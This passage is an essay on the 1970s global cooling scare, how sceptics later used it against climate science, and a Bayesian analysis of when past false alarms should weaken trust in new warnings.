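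By then the main worry in Washington was warming. *Between complacency and panic* (Henderson, 2020) describes a July 1977 memo to President Carter from his science adviser, Frank Press. Press warned that climate change could be catastrophic for harvests, markets and migration, but recommended a policy that was "neither complacent nor panicky", which in practice meant more research. Members of Congress were pushing for a national climate programme, and in 1978 Congress passed the National Climate Program Act, which provided for research, data collection and forecasting but put no limits on pollution.

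The Department of Energy started a separate research programme on carbon dioxide in the same year. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 1970s* uses a participant's papers to describe the programme, which was short-lived because the Reagan administration sharply cut its funding in 1981. Some of the official interest in climate had begun with a letter about an ice age, but much of the later money went to people studying warming.

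The United States seems to have taken no costly measures against cooling. Naylor found no evidence that the Nixon administration or the Department of Agriculture changed any economic policy in response to climate arguments. The department's staff said they had "a policy of plenty", and in December 1974 they were still playing down the prospect of climate change. Bryson and others at a Rockefeller Foundation meeting that year recommended building up food reserves, but climate arguments don't seem to have persuaded the government to take even that modest precaution. Naylor's evidence covers only the United States, so another government may have done more.

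The most extravagant proposal was to melt the Arctic ice cap. Gwynne wrote in *Newsweek* in 1975 that one suggested method was to cover it with black soot, which would absorb sunlight, but that climatologists thought such schemes might create greater problems than they solved. The CIA's analysts had mentioned melting the ice only as something a hungry and desperate country might attempt, and they too thought it might do more harm than good. No government seems to have tried it. Darkening the ice in 1975 would have added to the warming that followed.

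The warning may have done harm that doesn't show up in government spending. Naylor argues that weather and climate gave Nixon's officials a convenient explanation for high food prices, which drew attention away from their own decisions to sell off grain reserves and let the dollar fall. In April 1974 Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, told the United Nations that possible changes in the climate had "ominous" implications for food and population policy. Some social scientists complained that climatologists, agronomists and water experts had taken over the study of what caused the famine in the Sahel. This sort of harm is hard to measure, and bad weather did contribute to the food crisis.

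### Whether to warn the public

Some scientists at the time worried more about their own credibility. *Raising the Alarm* (Henderson, 2014) describes a group of senior American scientists, including Helmut Landsberg, who believed that researchers should test claims among themselves before releasing them to the public. They criticised colleagues who used their scientific standing to push for policies. They were harsher about "prophets of doom", who they believed played on people's fears and left out the uncertainties. They thought that if scientists did this too often, the public would stop trusting them to solve environmental problems.

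Landsberg also had a more personal reason. He had spent his career trying to make climatology a useful discipline, and according to *Helmut Landsberg and the evolution of 20th century American climatology* (Henderson, 2017), he increasingly feared that public debates about the climate threatened that work. In a 1979 draft policy paper, he wrote that "being alert is wise" but "being alarmist is foolish".

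Stephen Schneider was much readier to speak in public than Landsberg, with whom Henderson (2014) pairs him in *The Dilemma of Reticence*. He wrote to a newspaper in 1971 as a junior researcher at NASA. Gavin (2011), in *Steve Schneider's first letter to the editor*, recalls that doing this without the director's permission could get someone fired. Schneider also defended his friend Bryson, writing in 1976 that the "vicious remarks" some colleagues made about Bryson's motives left him wondering who in the profession was being most unethical.

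Bryson was a military forecaster in the Pacific during the Second World War, and an admiral disregarded his warning of a typhoon that killed 790 men. Naylor thinks the experience helps explain why Bryson was so willing to publicise uncertain predictions. Walter Orr Roberts, who founded the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported that some scientists who considered Bryson's theories conjecture still thought he had done the public a service by raising the possibility.

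In 1989 Schneider described a "double ethical bind" in which a scientist has to be candid about doubts but has little hope of reaching the public without a simple and striking message. Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the ‘Double Ethical Bind’ of Climate Change*, quotes him as concluding that each scientist must find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and adding, "I hope that means being both."

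Landsberg seems to have been right to be cautious about Bryson's forecast, which failed within a few years. But Bryson's advice to store more food did not depend on that forecast, since a warming world can also have a run of bad harvests. Schneider argued for reserves on this basis in *The Genesis Strategy*. That was a better way to warn people, because they could prepare without first having to believe an uncertain prediction.

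Caution was also risky when the danger was real. Henderson shows that in the late 1970s, officials and senior scientists used the same language of moderation to justify studying global warming for longer before acting on fossil fuels. A minority of scientists and campaigners objected that delay would make the problem harder to solve.

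## How the episode became an argument against climate science

Global warming became a public issue in the United States after the hot summer of 1988, when, according to the American Institute of Physics history, a few outspoken scientists made people fully aware of it. Within three years, writers who doubted these scientists were bringing up the cooling stories. Bray's 1991 article was an early example. In 1992 the climatologist Robert Balling wrote that many outspoken scientists of the late 1970s had expected another ice age, and that those who expected warming were "in the minority at the time". Peterson and colleagues, who quote him, found the opposite for those years. Even McFarlane's collection, which leaned towards cooling, has slightly more warming papers than cooling papers by then.

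In Inside Science's *My 1975 ‘Cooling World’ Story Doesn’t Make Today’s Climate Scientists Wrong* (2014), Peter Gwynne, who wrote the *Newsweek* article, recalled two ways people used the old stories. Dixy Lee Ray, a former chair of the Atomic Energy Commission, treated them as typical climate scares, which in her view always turned out to be untrue. Others cited them as proof that the atmosphere really was cooling. Ray's argument outlasted this second one, which it contradicts by assuming that Gwynne's article was wrong.

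By 2004 some writers had added a claim about scientists' motives. In Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear*, a character says that all climate scientists once believed an ice age was coming, but that when global warming came along "they immediately recognized the advantages", because a crisis attracts money. Christopher Horner claimed in 2007 that panic over cooling had led to massive funding for climate research, although the planned first-year budget for the government's new climate centre was only $1.4 million. The climatologist Patrick Michaels suggested, less cynically, that scientists had "predictably followed the temperature". His explanation doesn't fit the dates very well, because the share of papers pointing to warming rose sharply from 1975, when the records still showed a cooler north.

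The story also reached people who were not campaigning against climate policy. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 1999 that "orthodox scientific opinion" had recently held that the world was in a phase of cooling. His statement is nearly right if taken literally, because most researchers in the early 1970s accepted that temperatures had fallen. But many readers would have thought he meant that scientists had forecast more cooling.

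### A quotation with 20,000 years missing

On 28 July 2003 Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate's environment committee, told the Senate that people raising the alarm about warming sounded "very much like those who warned us in the 1970s" of catastrophic cooling. He read out the opening of Gwynne's article, a sentence from *Time*, and a 1974 statement by the National Science Board. The last two only reported that temperatures had been falling. His best evidence that an official body had expected an ice age was a 1972 statement by the same board. According to Skeptical Science, he submitted an article by James Schlesinger, President Carter's former Energy Secretary, with his speech, and he probably took the 1972 statement from it.

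Three weeks earlier, the *Washington Post* had published an article in which Schlesinger argued that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough to be sure what was causing the recent warming. Chavan (2003) quotes his warning against "prematurely embracing certitudes and losing open-mindedness" in *Science Still Uncertain About Global Warming*. The table compares the board's passage, which Peterson and colleagues reprint, with the part Schlesinger quoted.

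| What the board wrote in 1972, in order | Schlesinger's version |
|---|---|
| Judging from past interglacials, the present warm time "should be drawing to an end" | Kept |
| "A long period of considerably colder temperatures" will follow | Replaced by dots |
| This will lead to the next glacial age | Kept |
| That age is "some 20,000 years from now" | Left out |
| It is "possible, or even likely" that people have already changed the climate of the near future | Left out |
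| Cleared forests, dust and industrial waste should make the Earth reflect more sunlight | Left out |
| Carbon dioxide should raise the temperature | Left out |
| Scientists can estimate the combined effect only "in terms of direction, not of amount" | Left out |

The board had put the ice age 20,000 years away. Without that date, "drawing to an end" sounds like a warning for people alive at the time, and Inhofe took it that way. He told senators that the board had been talking about the same time frame as those who now feared warming, though the dispute over warming was about the next century or so.

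Schlesinger was arguing that scientists knew too little to be certain, and one of his cuts weakened that case. He left out the board's statement that people might already have put the climate on a different path. The board listed influences toward both warming and cooling, so it made no forecast for the near future. Those sentences would have supported him better than the one he quoted. The cut to the first sentence matters less. The board did expect a long cold period before the ice age itself and didn't say when that period would start, so even the full sentence might have worried a reader in 1972.

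### Four scares in a century

Crichton testified before Inhofe's committee in September 2005. RealClimate lists the imminent ice age among the claims that Crichton, Inhofe and another witness made between them. A year later, Inhofe shifted his criticism from scientists to journalists. In *Senate Floor Speech on Global Warming and the Media*, Inhofe (2006) said that the press had promoted four climate scares since 1895, alternating between cold and heat. He took much of this history from *Fire and Ice*, the Business & Media Institute report. His examples included a *Chicago Tribune* headline of August 1923, "Scientist Says Arctic Ice Will Wipe Out Canada".

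Some of his examples were not false alarms. In 1939 *Time* reported that weathermen had no doubt the world was growing warmer, at least for the time being, and they were right, since temperatures had been rising since the 1880s. He also read out three ominous quotations without their dates, then revealed that they were from the 1970s. He said all three had warned of a coming ice age, but two of them, from *Newsweek* and the *New York Times*, were about food.

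Inhofe then broadened the argument so that it no longer depended on the cooling scare alone. He said people often asked him what would happen if he was wrong about global warming. He answered that the history of environmentalism was "chock full of predictions of doom that never came true", and mentioned overpopulation, scarce resources, mass starvation and the death of the oceans.

*Newsweek* replied the following month with an article by Jerry Adler, a senior editor, which a website has reposted as *climate change prediction perils*. Adler conceded that Gwynne's story had been "spectacularly wrong about the near-term future", but denied that it was wrong "in the journalistic sense of 'inaccurate'", because some scientists had thought the Earth might be cooling. He added that *Newsweek* had run another ice-age story as late as 1992. That story described a theory by John Hamaker, an amateur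 scientist, that slight warming might bring more snow to places like northern Greenland, and that the snow would reflect enough sunlight to bring back the glaciers.

Adler compared the cooling story to warnings that a giant meteorite might hit the Earth. No such impact has wiped out life so far, but he did not think journalists were dupes or alarmists for reporting the danger. He wrote that citizens could judge for themselves what precautions were sensible, and had done so in the 1970s. The comparison works for a report that something might happen. But Gwynne had also written that meteorologists were almost unanimous about the harm to farming, and a claim about how far experts agree can be factually inaccurate.

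Adler's piece satisfied neither side. In Newswatch's *Newsweek Changes Media Climate 31 Years after Global Cooling Story* (2006), a critic called it a correction and complained that Adler still would not blame the magazine for an "incredible failure". *Global cooling, again* (2006), written by climate scientists for RealClimate, called his defence "rather self-serving" because the headline and most of the text had implied cooling. It advised people not to get their science from the mass media if they could find something better.

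### How page 64 became a cover

People who cited Gwynne's article often exaggerated its prominence. In 2009 the columnist George Will called it a cover story. The radio host Rush Limbaugh has made the same mistake, according to *Scientific American*'s *For Its 40th Birthday, Let's Retire Newsweek's Global Cooling Story*. In 2011 Newt Gingrich, then running for president, told a voter in New Hampshire that *Newsweek* and *Time* had announced a new ice age on their covers, with a picture of "the Earth covered in ice". *The Forgotten Ice Age* (Adler, 2011) quotes him as adding that many of the scientists were still alive and had been "absolutely convinced". None of the four scientists Gwynne named had forecast an ice age, or even future temperatures.

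That March, Senator John Barrasso had said that "the same scientists" who were now predicting the end of the world from warming had predicted it from cooling 40 years earlier. Stephen Schneider is the best example of someone who warned about both. He told Kruglinski (2006), in *Whatever Happened to Global Cooling?*, that he had talked about cooling but had also explained what was wrong with the idea "within three years". His account seems fair, since Peterson and colleagues list a paper he co-wrote in 1974 among the papers on warming. Schneider changed his mind because he found errors in his own calculation, which is a reason to trust his later work more.

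By 2013 a fake *Time* cover, supposedly from 1977, was circulating online. It showed a penguin on the ice and the headline "How to Survive the Coming Ice Age". It often appeared next to a real *Time* cover from 2006 about global warming, so that the magazine seemed to have reversed itself. Snopes traced the picture to the issue of 9 April 2007, whose real headline was "The Global Warming Survival Guide". *Time* pointed out the forgery in 2013, but the image was circulating again in 2019.

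In 2017 *Politico* reported that an adviser had shown President Trump a printout of the fake cover, and that his staff learned it was fake before he mentioned it in public. FactCheck.org's *Trump Clings to Inaccurate Climate Change Talking Points* (2024) recounts the episode. The real 1974 *Time* article would have served the same purpose, although its title ends in a question mark and its claims are conditional.

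### What Gwynne said in 2014

Gwynne gave two accounts of his article in 2014. In January, during record cold on the East Coast, he said in an interview published by Scientific American, "I stand by it. It was accurate at the time." He admitted that the style was overheated and said the magazine might have "pushed the envelope" rather further than he would have liked. He also said the piece was about the thinking of "a certain group in a certain niche of climatology". The article's words "almost unanimous" would have given readers in 1975 little hint of that.

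In May he criticized himself more harshly in an article for Inside Science, writing that the hypotheses he had reported were "seriously incomplete" and that he had not told the full story. Climate science had not justified the link he drew between cooling and tornadoes, and his forecast of damage to the world's food production "had scant research to back it". The scientists he wrote about did have real reasons to think the world might be cooling. He insisted that his old story was no reason to doubt climate scientists now, because they had learned so much since.

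The two accounts are compatible if "accurate" means only that some scientists held the views he reported. But the article was mainly about damage to harvests, so his concession about food covers much more than a few excited phrases. Knight Science Journalism pointed out that he had offered no support in 1975 for the near-unanimity he claimed, and that he still did "not quite take his old story back".

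The retraction made little difference to how politicians used the story. In March 2015 Senator Ted Cruz told an interviewer that he had looked at the *Newsweek* article that morning. He presented climate science as a pretext for government control of energy and compared himself to Galileo.

### Trump at the United Nations

Trump has dated the scare to the 1920s, half a century too early. In 2024 he told a podcast host that people in that decade had thought the planet was going to freeze. At a rally that June, he had said there was a picture of a cold Earth at the time, adding "I think it was on Time Magazine". FactCheck.org looked for such an article from the 1920s and could not find one.

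Trump repeated the claim at the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September 2025. According to FactCheck.org's *Trump Misleads on Climate Change and Renewables at U.N.* (2025), he said that it "used to be global cooling" and that in the 1920s and 1930s "they said global cooling will kill the world". He said people had then warned of global warming until it started getting cooler, and now they called it climate change "because that way they can't miss". Waldman (2025), in *‘Con,’ ‘scam,’ ‘hoax’*, gives nearly the same wording. Walling and Borenstein (2025), in *Trump called climate change a ‘con job’ at the United Nations*, reported that he also said the predictions of the United Nations and many others "were wrong" and had come from "stupid people".

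Newspapers printed some ice-age stories in the 1920s, including the ones Inhofe found. But Inhofe himself said the press had turned to warming by the 1930s, and in 1933 the *New York Times* reported America's longest warm spell since 1776. Scientists also still use the term "global warming". FactCheck.org found it in more than 100,000 academic papers from the previous two years.

### What the correction leaves standing

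Sceptics can accept all these corrections and still have a good argument. *Newsweek* confidently forecast poor harvests, and its readers had no way of knowing how little research supported the forecast. Tom Wigley made much the same complaint about Gribbin's book. Adler was right that citizens can judge what is prudent, but to do that they need to know how strong the evidence is.

Correcting the history makes this argument stronger. If most of the relevant papers in 1975 already pointed to warming, *Newsweek* served its readers worse than it would have if scientists had agreed on cooling. When a magazine now reports that scientists agree about a danger, readers may reasonably ask how the writer knows.

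The reply is that press reports are weaker evidence of what scientists think than papers, surveys and official assessments, which record their views more directly. Gwynne's "almost unanimous" was a second-hand report, and a careless magazine article is no reason to trust those records less. In 1975 a reader could have checked his story against the National Academy of Sciences report he quoted, which said that nobody could yet forecast the climate. Today's assessments support the central claim about warming, that the world is heating up and people are the main cause.

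Journalists still exaggerate warnings about warming. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Many headline writers turned this into a claim that only 12 years were left to act, and some Democratic politicians repeated it. FactCheck.org explains that the panel had set no such deadline. The headline writers' mistake is not evidence against the panel's findings.

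This reply is hard for ordinary readers to act on, because few of them will ever open an official assessment. They depend on other people, including those who cite the cooling scare, to summarise it fairly. A senator listening to Inhofe in 2003 could not have known that the board's sentence was missing its date.

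## When a past false alarm counts against a new warning

A listener who gets a fair summary of the cooling scare, with all the dates left in, still has to decide what it has to do with the next warning she hears. Premise 3 of the argument from past false alarms is that the new warning is of the same kind as the old one, and people who use the argument rarely explain what they mean by this. A mistaken forecast in 1975 can't affect whether a later danger is real, only how far we should trust the people who warn us of it or the methods they use. So "of the same kind" has to mean that whatever caused the old mistake, such as careless reporting or a bad forecasting method, may also have led to the new warning.

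### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

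The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves confidence in the claim unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American deaths in 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of that year died during it, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died were about 1 to 114. Suppose we learn that this person was 75 or older. Of those who died, 57 per cent were that old, compared with 5.6 per cent of those who lived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. The odds rise to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2 per cent.

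The numbers in this example are invented. Someone warns us of a disaster that we had given a 20 per cent chance, and we think the source is equally likely to be careful or careless. Either kind of source would warn us of 80 per cent of real dangers. When there is no danger, a careful source still raises the alarm 10 per cent of the time, and a careless one 40 per cent. On average, we would hear a warning 25 per cent of the time when there was no danger, so the likelihood ratio is 80 to 25, or 3.2. The warning raises the odds of disaster from 1 to 4, or 0.25, to 0.8, a probability of 44.4 per cent.

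Then we pick at random one past occasion when there was no danger, and find that the same source raised the alarm. A careless source is four times as likely as a careful one to have done this, so the chance that ours is careless rises from 50 to 80 per cent. That lowers the likelihood ratio of the new warning to about 2.4, and the probability we give to the disaster falls to 37 per cent.

| What we learn about the past (invented numbers) | Chance that the source is careless | Belief in the new warning |
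|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 44.4% |
| The same source raised a false alarm on one occasion picked at random | 80% | 37.0% |
| A loosely related source raised a false alarm | 55% | 43.0% |
| A critic searched 20 occasions and found a false alarm by the same source | 53% | 43.5% |
| The same source raised 4 false alarms on 10 occasions picked at random | 96% | 34.1% |
| The same source raised 1 false alarm on 10 occasions picked at random | 9% | 60.9% |

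A false alarm from a different source counts against a new warning only if the two sources have something in common. If they share no training, data or methods, belief in the new warning stays at 44.4 per cent. The third row assumes a weak connection, such as belonging to the same broad profession, so one source's mistake makes us slightly more suspicious of the other.

False alarms can lower our belief in the danger by a limited amount. Even if we were certain that the source was careless, our belief would fall only to 33 per cent, because a careless source still warns more often when the danger is real. If a source warned equally often with or without a danger, its warning would not be evidence either way, and we would return to the 20 per cent we started with. Discrediting a warning therefore removes a reason to believe in the danger without giving us a reason to think we are safe.

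### Cases picked because they failed

People who cite the cooling scare picked it because it failed, which makes it much weaker evidence than a false alarm picked at random from past warnings, as the fourth row of the table shows. If a careful source has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm on each of 20 occasions, it has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of raising at least one, and a careless source is almost certain to raise one. A critic who looks for a false alarm will therefore probably find one whichever kind of source it is. Finding one should lower belief by less than one percentage point, compared with more than seven for a false alarm picked at random.

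*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018), a statistics paper, uses the same formula for a researcher who runs many tests and reports the best result. If there is no real effect, and each of 20 tests has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to find one, the chance of at least one such result is 64 per cent. The paper also shows that a biased reporter can make a false claim look well supported even after disclosing half of the data. Senator Inhofe's long list of environmental predictions that never came true has the same weakness, since he listed only the failures.

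The last two rows of the table show why a fair sample is better. Four false alarms on ten randomly picked occasions would lower belief to 34.1 per cent. One false alarm on ten would raise it to 60.9 per cent, because the source gave no warning on the other nine. Someone who heard only about the one false alarm would lower their belief when they should raise it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, discusses a similar case in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* A salesman wants you to believe that a box contains a diamond. He isn't allowed to say anything false about the box, but he can leave out things he knows. The right response depends on how he chooses what to tell you.

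A reader's comment on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* illustrates this with a game show. There is money behind one of three doors. You choose door 1, and the host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it. Your best choice now depends on the host's rule, though you see the same thing whichever rule he follows. If he always opens an empty door that you did not choose, you should switch to door 3. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally good. If he opens a door only when you have chosen the money, you should stay with door 1.

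In practice we seldom know how a critic chose an example. According to *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), a correct Bayesian reasoner considers how likely the other side was to withhold evidence as well as how likely it was to disclose it. A practical difficulty, described in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), is that the recipient may not know how much evidence the sender had to choose from. Nobody has recorded how many past warnings Bray or Inhofe considered before settling on cooling.

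A critic's choice of example is sometimes weak evidence in favour of the people being criticised. If critics have searched hard for a failed scientific consensus and the best they can find is a disputed hypothesis that a few magazines exaggerated, there may be few better examples. But critics may prefer the cooling scare because it makes a good joke about warming rather than because it is their strongest case.

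### Which past cases to count

To draw a fair sample, we first have to decide what to sample from. Any event belongs to many groups, and the share of cases that turned out a given way, called the base rate, differs from group to group. In the encyclopedia's example, the American's chance of dying was 0.9 per cent based on the whole population and 8.2 per cent based on people aged 75 or over. Narrowing the group by sex, job or blood pressure would give another figure each time. A reference class is the set of past cases to which we compare a new one, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

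The cooling scare belongs to several reference classes:

- As a press alarm, it belongs with scares about food, crime and disease. Newspapers have printed many false ones, but nobody has a full list, so the base rate is unknown.
- As a climate forecast from its own period, it was an exception. Of the papers in Peterson and colleagues' count that pointed either way, 86 per cent pointed to warming, which is what happened.
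- As a scientific hypothesis that only a minority held, it belongs with many ideas that failed and some that succeeded. Most geologists rejected the idea that continents move for decades before they accepted a version of it in the 1960s.
- As a prediction of the end of civilisation, it belongs to a class in which every prediction has failed so far.

Someone who wants to dismiss a new warning can choose the last class, and someone who wants to defend climate scientists can choose the second. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander reports that users of the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis".

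The reference class problem has no general solution. Hans Reichenbach, writing in the first half of the twentieth century, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But several classes may be equally narrow, and a very narrow one may contain no past cases. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects every major account of probability, including those that treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), Roth and Tolbert argue that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. Such methods could therefore help a weather service with thousands of storm warnings, but not someone judging one new warning of catastrophe.

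The worked example suggests a way to choose a class. Past warnings matter because they help us judge whether a source is reliable, so the best class contains warnings that share the features that make them reliable or unreliable. These include how well the forecasters understood the cause, whether other experts had checked their work, and whether they had predicted anything correctly before. "Warnings about the climate" is a poor class by this test because it includes both Lowell Ponte's book and the Charney report. Ponte could hardly find a good source for his predictions, while the Charney panel was checking other people's calculations. People will still disagree about which features matter, but they can argue about them before they know what result each class will produce.

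### Laudan's list of failed theories

Philosophers have had this dispute about science as a whole, with each side picking the cases that suited it. Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that scientists eventually admit their celebrated discoveries to be "ridiculous mistakes", and concluded that later generations would look down on much of the science of his day. Two years later the editor Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt, and the physiologist Charles Richet replied with examples of its successes. In 1823 two chemists had been almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later others had isolated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* calls Richet's reply an "optimistic induction".

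The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan. He was attacking a form of scientific realism, the view that successful theories are probably close to the truth and that the things they describe probably exist. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) listed twelve once-successful theories that relied on things scientists no longer believe in, including phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off, and the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light. He wrote that for every highly successful theory whose central terms we still think refer to real things, "one could find half a dozen" successful theories whose terms do not. The argument is that if success was a poor guide to truth in the past, today's successful theories may well be false too.

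Moti Mizrahi objected that Laudan's list was not a fair sample. He collected 124 theories and picked 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned only 15 per cent of the 40 and still accepted 72 per cent. Random sampling is a better way to choose cases, but it does not fully answer Laudan, because a survey taken when phlogiston was accepted would have counted it as a success. Mizrahi's figures show that most theories in his sample have not been overturned yet, but the dispute is about whether they will be.

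Peter Lewis's reply is about base rates and applies directly to warnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with invented numbers. Suppose that only 1 theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5 per cent of false ones do. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones succeed. Success is a good test here, since a true theory is 20 times as likely as a false one to succeed, but true theories are so rare that most successful theories are false.

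In the same way, most past warnings of catastrophe could be false because catastrophes are rare, even if the people who gave the warnings were good at spotting catastrophes. A long list of false alarms would not then show that warnings are worthless. But this only partly helps someone who wants us to believe a new warning, because in Lewis's example a successful theory still has only about a 29 per cent chance of being true. A sceptic can reasonably start from a low probability, and whoever gives the warning has to provide strong enough evidence to overcome it.

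Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied that scientists often keep the parts of an old theory that made it work. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity but made sure that Newton's law still followed from his own theory as a special case. Kyle Stanford answered that these parts are too easy to identify with hindsight, because we use present theories to decide which parts of the old ones were good. His worry is fair in general, but it applies less to the cooling forecast of 1971. Schneider corrected the forecast before scientists knew that the world was warming, so he did not use hindsight to find the good parts.

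John Norton's simpler objection in *Realism* is that the argument ignores the evidence for present theories. He asks whether a modern chemist should give up the oxygen theory of burning because the phlogiston theory failed. He writes that past failure "counsels caution" when scientists judge the evidence for a present theory, but cannot replace that evidence. He also points out that Laudan never called his argument an induction, although later philosophers usually treat it as one.

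Norton's objection seems right, and it also applies to the argument from past false alarms. In the worked example, we knew only the danger's starting probability and that someone had warned of it. A person who can examine the evidence for the danger has less need to judge the source. Most people cannot check the evidence themselves, and the source's track record matters most to them.

### Warnings that only look like false alarms

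Some warnings seem false only because people averted the harm, or because the forecast depended on a condition that never came about. In other cases the forecaster said that the harm was possible but unlikely, and was right.

A forecaster who gives a flood a 10 per cent chance will see no flood nine times out of ten if the estimate is right. When no flood comes, someone who said there was no chance gains little credit over that forecaster, because the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is 0.9. If the forecaster had said 95 per cent, the ratio would be 0.05, and the absence of a flood would seriously damage the forecaster's reputation. A failed warning should therefore reduce a forecaster's credibility more when the forecaster was more confident. The National Academy of Sciences panel lost almost no credibility by allowing "a finite probability" of serious cooling within a century,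 but Reid Bryson lost a good deal by telling senators that northern temperatures would probably fall for at least four decades.

The year 2000 computer bug is the usual example of a predicted disaster that either was never going to happen or was skilfully prevented. For decades, programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might treat the year 2000 as 1900. People warned of failures in banks, power stations and aircraft. Governments and companies spent several years checking and repairing their systems, at a cost often estimated at $300 billion or more. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

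The Y2K fault was real. In Sheffield, an unrepaired hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and produced wrong Down's syndrome risk results for more than 150 pregnant women. Without the repairs made elsewhere, there would have been many more such errors in bills, payrolls and records. To that extent, the warning was correct and the repairs prevented harm.

It is much less clear that anyone averted a general collapse. Italy and South Korea spent far less on repairs than the United States or Britain and also had few serious problems, which is some evidence that the most frightening predictions were false alarms. But those countries also used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, and some of their organisations could fix faults as they appeared, so the comparison cannot reliably show what would have happened if nobody had done anything. Repairs probably averted harm in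 ordinary offices, while the warnings about the end of modern life were mostly a false alarm.

Calling Rasool and Schneider's aerosol forecast a false alarm misstates why it failed. They wrote that a fourfold increase in haze could trigger an ice age. Haze never increased that much, so the absence of an ice age is not evidence against the forecast. Scientists found its errors by checking the calculation. Clean-air laws also averted a little harm, though mostly by accident.

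A forecaster whose warning failed can always use these distinctions as an excuse, claiming that people listened, that the condition was not met, or that the danger was only ever a possibility. Such a claim is credible if the forecaster stated the condition or the probability beforehand, or if there is evidence that somebody acted on the warning. Rasool and Schneider stated their condition in print. Bryson has no such defence for his forecast to the Senate, because nothing people did between 1973 and the end of the decade could explain why northern temperatures stopped falling so soon.

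### Predictions that nobody could record as correct

Every prediction of human extinction that anyone can look up has failed. Given that we are alive to check, the record would contain only failures whether extinction warnings are usually sound or usually foolish, because nobody would survive a correct one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and by this reasoning the record should not change our beliefs.

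The same problem affects forecasts. In March 2026 the average user of Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats a caveat that the site's estimates are probably too optimistic, because forecasters can safely predict survival: "points won't matter if everybody dies."

This objection is weak in the case of the cooling scare, because failed harvests would have left plenty of people to record them. So would an ice age, since humans lived through the last one. Critics can fairly count failed warnings of famine, war or epidemic alongside those that came true.

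Even for extinction, our survival so far may be evidence about the risk. Suppose there had been 20 separate dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving them all would be only about 12 per cent, so our survival seems to be evidence that the risks were smaller than that. Some object that we could not have observed anything else, and philosophers have not settled who is right. A practical way round the dispute is to check whether the people now warning of extinction were right about smaller disasters and near misses, which leave survivors.

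### When a doubtful warning is still worth acting on

A bad track record should change what we do about a warning only if it lowers the probability of disaster below the level at which a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and a $5 billion precaution would halve it. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent, because 10 per cent of the $50 billion saved is $5 billion. In the worked example, one false alarm lowered our belief from 44.4 to 37 per cent. This reduces the expected saving from about $22 billion to $18.5 billion, which is still far more than the precaution costs.

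The obvious objection is that this reasoning can justify anything. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, the same precaution is worth buying at a probability of 0.01 per cent, and few people can tell a danger with that probability from one that does not exist. Anyone who wants money spent can imagine a larger disaster to justify it. In an extreme case that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to reward you later. However little you believe him, he can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Almost everyone agrees that you should keep the wallet, but there is no agreed explanation of what is wrong with the calculation.

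Part of the answer is that precautions can also cause disasters. In 1975 someone could have defended covering the Arctic ice with soot on the grounds that even a tiny chance of an ice age was intolerable. But there was also some chance of runaway melting, which soot would have made worse. Once we count unlikely disasters on both sides, they may largely cancel out, and then the risk of an ice age no longer justifies such a drastic measure. Storing grain was a much better precaution because it would have helped whether the climate cooled or warmed.

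The calculation also needs a justified estimate of the probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no historical data behind them and no standard method. Some of the sceptics in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, say that giving such a probability is invalid. They have a point about false precision, since multiplying a guess by an enormous number gives a result no more reliable than the guess. But even without an estimate, a government still has to decide whether to pay for a precaution. If it declines, it is acting as though the danger were below the threshold, and it needs a reason for that too.

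## How often past warnings proved false

Whether a precaution is worth taking depends partly on how often similar warnings come true. Lists of embarrassing failures can't show this, because the warnings in them were chosen for having failed. An estimate requires a collection of past warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. AgWeb's *Doomsday Addiction*, an opinion piece on an American farming site, quotes the *New York Times* reporting in 1978 that there was "no end in sight" to the northern cooling, and a year later that the North Pole might melt. But the warning about the Pole has held up fairly well, as the Arctic's summer ice has shrunk by more than a third since 1979.

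### Thirty-one alarms about technology

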